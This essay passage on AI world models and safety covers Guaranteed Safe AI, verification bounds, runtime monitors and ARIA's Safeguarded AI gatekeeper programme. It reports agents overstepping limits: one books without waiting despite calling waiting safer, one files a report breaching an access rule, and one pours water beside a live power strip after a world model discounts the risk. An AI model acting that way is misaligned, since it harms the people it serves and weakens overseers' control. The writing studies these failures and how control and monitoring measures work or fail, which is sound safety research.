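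| Unused | The world model predicts that evidence will be lost, and the agent deletes the file anyway | No |

A single incident often doesn't reveal whether the world model lacked a rule or misapplied it. In one of the recorded workflows, for example, an agent used a world model to check a compliance report before filing it. The world model found no personal data in the report and no misuse of records, and rated its risk as zero. The agent filed the report, and the evaluation recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases.

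Adding the rule and asking again would show whether the prediction was wrong because the rule was missing. If the prediction stays wrong, the world model needs better knowledge of what follows from the facts, which may require more training or a trial in a copy of the environment. Changing the predictions and checking whether the agent's actions change to match would test whether the agent uses them.

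A richer representation would help most with omissions, including missing human context such as who owns a file or who can give permission. It can also prevent some wrong predictions, as DreamGuard's false alarms without a history show. But it can't make an agent act on a prediction. Qian and colleagues' agents failed even with perfect predictions available, and the theorem that capable agents contain world models doesn't guarantee that they use them.

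An agent may ignore its own foresight in the same way. One of Zhao and colleagues' agents, which had no separate world model, had to book a group reservation. It wrote that waiting for the provider's answer would be "safer", then submitted the booking without waiting.

Binding checks stop the agent from ignoring a warning, but they make a wrong prediction more serious, because the agent can't overrule it. A world model's output can also mention a danger and then discount it. In a household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and instructed the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's output stated that the strip was still live, but also that pouring was the point of the task and that careful pouring could manage the danger.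 It put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the guardrail let the agent pour.

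## Guaranteed Safe AI: a world model written in advance

The guardrail that let an agent pour water next to a live power strip relied on a language model's estimate of the risk, which nobody could check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using proofs instead. People would specify in advance how an AI system's actions affect the world and which effects are acceptable, and a program would prove that the system stays within those limits.

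The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of what follows from the system's actions. The safety specification defines what is acceptable, for example that the chance of anyone getting hurt is at most 0.01%. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove things about the system's inputs and outputs. It could prove that a robot turns left whenever its camera shows an obstacle on the right, but not that the robot won't break the vase.

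Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people could let an AI they don't fully trust search for the proof and trust only the checker. But the checker checks the proof only against the model and the specification. If the model omits the vase, the checker will accept a valid proof that walking straight across the room damages nothing.

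Guaranteed Safe AI is a demanding version of the view that facts and rules are enough. Reiter's axioms assumed a complete list of the ways an action can change each fact. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution if possible. The model can leave out everything else. A specification that protects vases therefore forces the modeller to include them, but someone still has to think of vases when writing the specification. MuZero's training, by contrast, includes only what affects the reward.

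### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities. People test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature |
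| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound simplification includes everything that can happen, though it may also include things that cannot. At level 5, a guarantee must hold in every possible world, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. A proof that a program sorts every list correctly meets this standard, but few statements about physical harm do.

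DreamGuard's network, which people can't inspect, would be at level 1. World models that language models write as programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Auditors would need to catch many omissions, since most of the language models that Djaffal and colleagues tested left out most of the expected features of open-ended situations.

One system can combine several levels. Engineers might use a very strong model for a robot's own sensors and a weaker one for the people around it.

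### Unknowns without probabilities

If a robot has slipped on 2% of several thousand crossings, its model can assign slipping a 2% probability. Nobody has such records of what a visiting child will do. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that cannot be given a probability. The model lists what the child might do, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for each possibility.

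Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance of breaking the vase, and the model gives these figures:

| What the child does | Fast crossing | Slow crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays outside | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Stands by the wall | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Runs across the room | 4% | 0.6% |

The slow crossing passes, and the fast one fails because of the 4%, no matter how rarely children run. If the designers had guessed that the child stays outside 90% of the time and does each of the other things 5% of the time, the fast crossing would have passed with an average of about 0.3%. But if children ran half the time and otherwise stayed outside, the true average would be about 2%.

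Because of this caution, the more the model allows people to do, the fewer plans pass. If the child might throw the vase at the wall, no crossing passes. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, offers a partial solution. Its example specification counts harm only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing and the unknowns turned out the same way. If the child would have thrown the vase anyway, the broken vase doesn't count against the robot.

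Krakovna and colleagues could make this comparison only in a simulator. A written model also allows it, because the verifier can keep the child's behaviour fixed while changing the robot's. But the result applies only to the child's behaviour as the model describes it.

### The omitted route

Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most 0.01% within the model. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the real world contains a harmful route that the model omits. In the worst case, harm is certain if the route exists, so the overall bound is

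0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.01%

This is about a hundred times the proven figure. Improving the proof hardly helps, whereas improving the model helps a great deal:

| Proven bound | Chance of an omitted route | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

If the omitted route led to harm only one time in ten, the bound in the first row would be about 0.11%, still eleven times the proven figure. The proof doesn't supply the 1%, so someone has to estimate it from experience with similar models or guess.

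Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof has at least probability (1 − ε)ⁿ of meeting its specification for n steps. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps, 90.5% for 1,000 and 36.8% for 10,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps are no safer than one of 1,000 unless the modellers find and correct errors in between.

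Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. A proof about a program normally assumes that the computer's memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it, much as the prediction in the Yale story depends on the gun staying loaded during the wait. But on some chips, rapidly accessing one row of memory can change the contents of an adjacent row.

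### Learning several explanations instead of writing one

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, wants to reduce the risk of omissions by having a machine learn many possible models. His Scientist AI (2025) learns a probabilistic model of competing explanations, so nobody has to write the world model in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues place an earlier version, the Cautious Scientist AI of 2024, at level 2.

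Suppose an agent proposes to delete the file under legal hold, and there are two explanations of how the company's backups work. With a probability of 95%, the nightly backup includes the file, and deleting it has a 0.1% chance of destroying evidence. With a probability of 5%, the backup skips the file, and deleting it certainly destroys evidence. An engineer who wrote down only the likelier explanation would get a risk of 0.1%. Keeping both gives

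0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

If the limit is 1%, a guardrail blocks the deletion. Suppose the company then tries to restore a copy of the file, which works 99% of the time if the backup includes the file and 2% of the time if it doesn't. A success raises the odds that the backup includes the file from 19:1 to about 940:1. The risk drops to about 0.2%, so the guardrail allows the deletion.

An ordinary neural network is often confidently wrong in new situations, and keeping several explanations is meant to prevent this. But calculating the right probability for every possible explanation takes far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training a large network to propose explanations roughly in proportion to their probability. More training would bring the network closer to the correct probabilities. They would also encourage explanations that can be translated into ordinary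 language and back, so people can inspect them.

A learned model can cover subjects too complicated to describe by hand, but it is harder to audit and can also omit things. If none of the explanations being considered includes the legal hold, the deletion may appear harmless under all of them. Halpern and colleagues' agent kept switching between left and right for the same reason.

### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

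Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical and social world accurately enough for such proofs to be useful. In chaotic systems, small errors grow until predictions are useless. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both highly accurate and understandable, and Worden, who wanted a checker to include a social model, conceded that it would predict poorly. People also change their behaviour in response to the system itself. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to show why millions of safe test miles may not predict future safety, but it is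 equally a problem for a model of drivers written before the cars arrived.

Their most general reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A written model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They also point out that theory has made engineering safer before. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better understanding later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. These are good reasons to write models down, but they don't show that the models will be complete enough to justify a figure like 0.01%.

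"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This may be true of an AI that deliberately seizes control, but an agent can also do damage by accident, without understanding its situation, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Even if an AI contains an accurate model, people may not be able to read and audit it.

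The more practical replies are to be cautious where the model is uncertain and to choose suitable domains. Dalrymple looked for applications that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it, and that small disturbances don't swamp the predictions. Balancing an electricity grid is a good candidate, because most of the difficulty comes from the number of components. The restriction is sensible, but accepting it means conceding much of the critics' case, because it rules out a general office agent that reads email, deletes files and deals with customers.

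### Checking the assumptions during use

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. Turning the system off may be dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, would need a second controller to bring it safely to a stop. If monitoring caught 90% of omitted routes in time, the bound of 1.01% would fall to about 0.11%.

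*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that raise an alarm when a system's behaviour differs significantly from the model. For example, if a robot has a 2% chance of slipping on each crossing according to the model, the chance of nine or more slips in 100 crossings is less than one in a thousand, so nine slips are good evidence that the model is wrong. But the alarm comes only after several slips, which is too late if a single one can be fatal. According to the paper, some recent monitors have no explicit guarantee of how soon they will raise an alarm.

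An alarm also may not show how much the danger has increased. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors typically report only whether a constraint has been violated, not the probability of failure. It may even be unclear which conditions apply, such as whether light drizzle counts as rain.

Some assumptions can't be monitored. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that not every verified property can be checked directly during use. For example, a specification that compares harm with what would have happened without the AI can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe that alternative.

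Missing variables are especially hard to detect. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists them among the sources of uncertainty and recommends that a system gather more information, hand over the decision or refrain from acting when its assumptions lack support. But the agent's predictions may still come true when a variable is missing. If the robot's model omits the vase, it predicts that the box will arrive, and the box does. An agent that deletes the held file sees disk space become free as predicted, and the damage appears only when the company needs the evidence.

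Monitoring needs a plan for what happens after an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each assumption. If a car's safety proof assumes that it can see at least 150 metres ahead, for instance, its engineers should specify:

- the assumption, which is 150 metres of visibility
- the sensor reading used to check it, and how often
- the reading at which the assumption no longer holds
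- what the car must do then, and how quickly
- who decides when normal driving may resume

The paper warns that monitors can also fail, for example because their information is out of date or they produce more alerts than people can handle.

Jie Zou of the University of York adds in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that a car must detect a change and work out what it implies for its safety. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a written model of the conditions for safe operation that a machine can check. The model combines rules, probabilities and causal relationships, and they illustrate it with automated driving. Such a model could connect fog to sensor range, and sensor range to a safe speed.

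A proof based on the old world model doesn't automatically apply to a corrected one. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), there is still little direct evidence that systems whose world models change continuously can be recertified automatically.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the UK government, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits.

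Dalrymple wanted the gatekeeper's model to cover all the causal pathways by which a particular system might cause harm. Teams of people would audit the model, because every proof would depend on it. He wanted to leave the ontology open, since no one can list everything the world contains. The programme would develop a common mathematical language in which experts, with help from AI, could write models and connect them. For example, a model of an epidemic could feed into a model of the power grid, because a lockdown changes when people use electricity. The language had to handle continuous physical processes, discrete steps and both kinds of uncertainty. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain.

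Researchers have since built some of the domain models. Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project was about coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a team that interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, then built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes. The page lists £59 million in funding for the programme and says the general toolkit is still being built and tested.

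The programme's aims have changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for this work went to the toolkit instead. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

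ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though the first-round projects could finish. Power grids and supply chains remain among the possible later uses. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the need for better security, so it is not evidence that modelling the physical world failed. But it makes an early test of the original claim in a physical domain less likely.

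For scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems or economies, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker aim, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still have the wrong infection rate.

### What people can specify today

Software is the easiest domain for a written model because people designed it and its rules are mostly exact. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme's verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another.

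Such proofs used to take so much work that they were practical only for small systems. AI is reducing that work. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that, in a four-week project, an AI system proved key security guarantees of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The system also identified known flaws in older versions and could not verify the protocol while they were present. People still provided input and review at key stages, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project.

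In software, engineers can specify the present state, the effects of each action and much of the relevant history. For example, a formal rule can forbid deleting a file from the time a legal hold begins until someone lifts the hold. Engineers also know many of the causes, because they designed the connections between the parts.

Proofs about physical systems depend more on assumptions. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves properties of a simplified model of the controller in Autoware, a software package for self-driving cars. It then tests in simulation whether the car gets close to its next target point when the real software stays within the limits that the proof assumes. This property is much narrower than safety in traffic.

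Nobody can yet write a specification that covers everything people would count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

Human context is easier to specify once people have turned it into an explicit rule. Dalrymple and colleagues think a machine that provably refuses anyone without the correct credentials is an achievable early goal. Similarly, engineers could build a file server that deletes a file under legal hold only with a key from the legal department, and prove that no program can get around this. An agent on that server would not need to know about lawsuits, but the proof would not protect a file that the lawyers forgot to mark.
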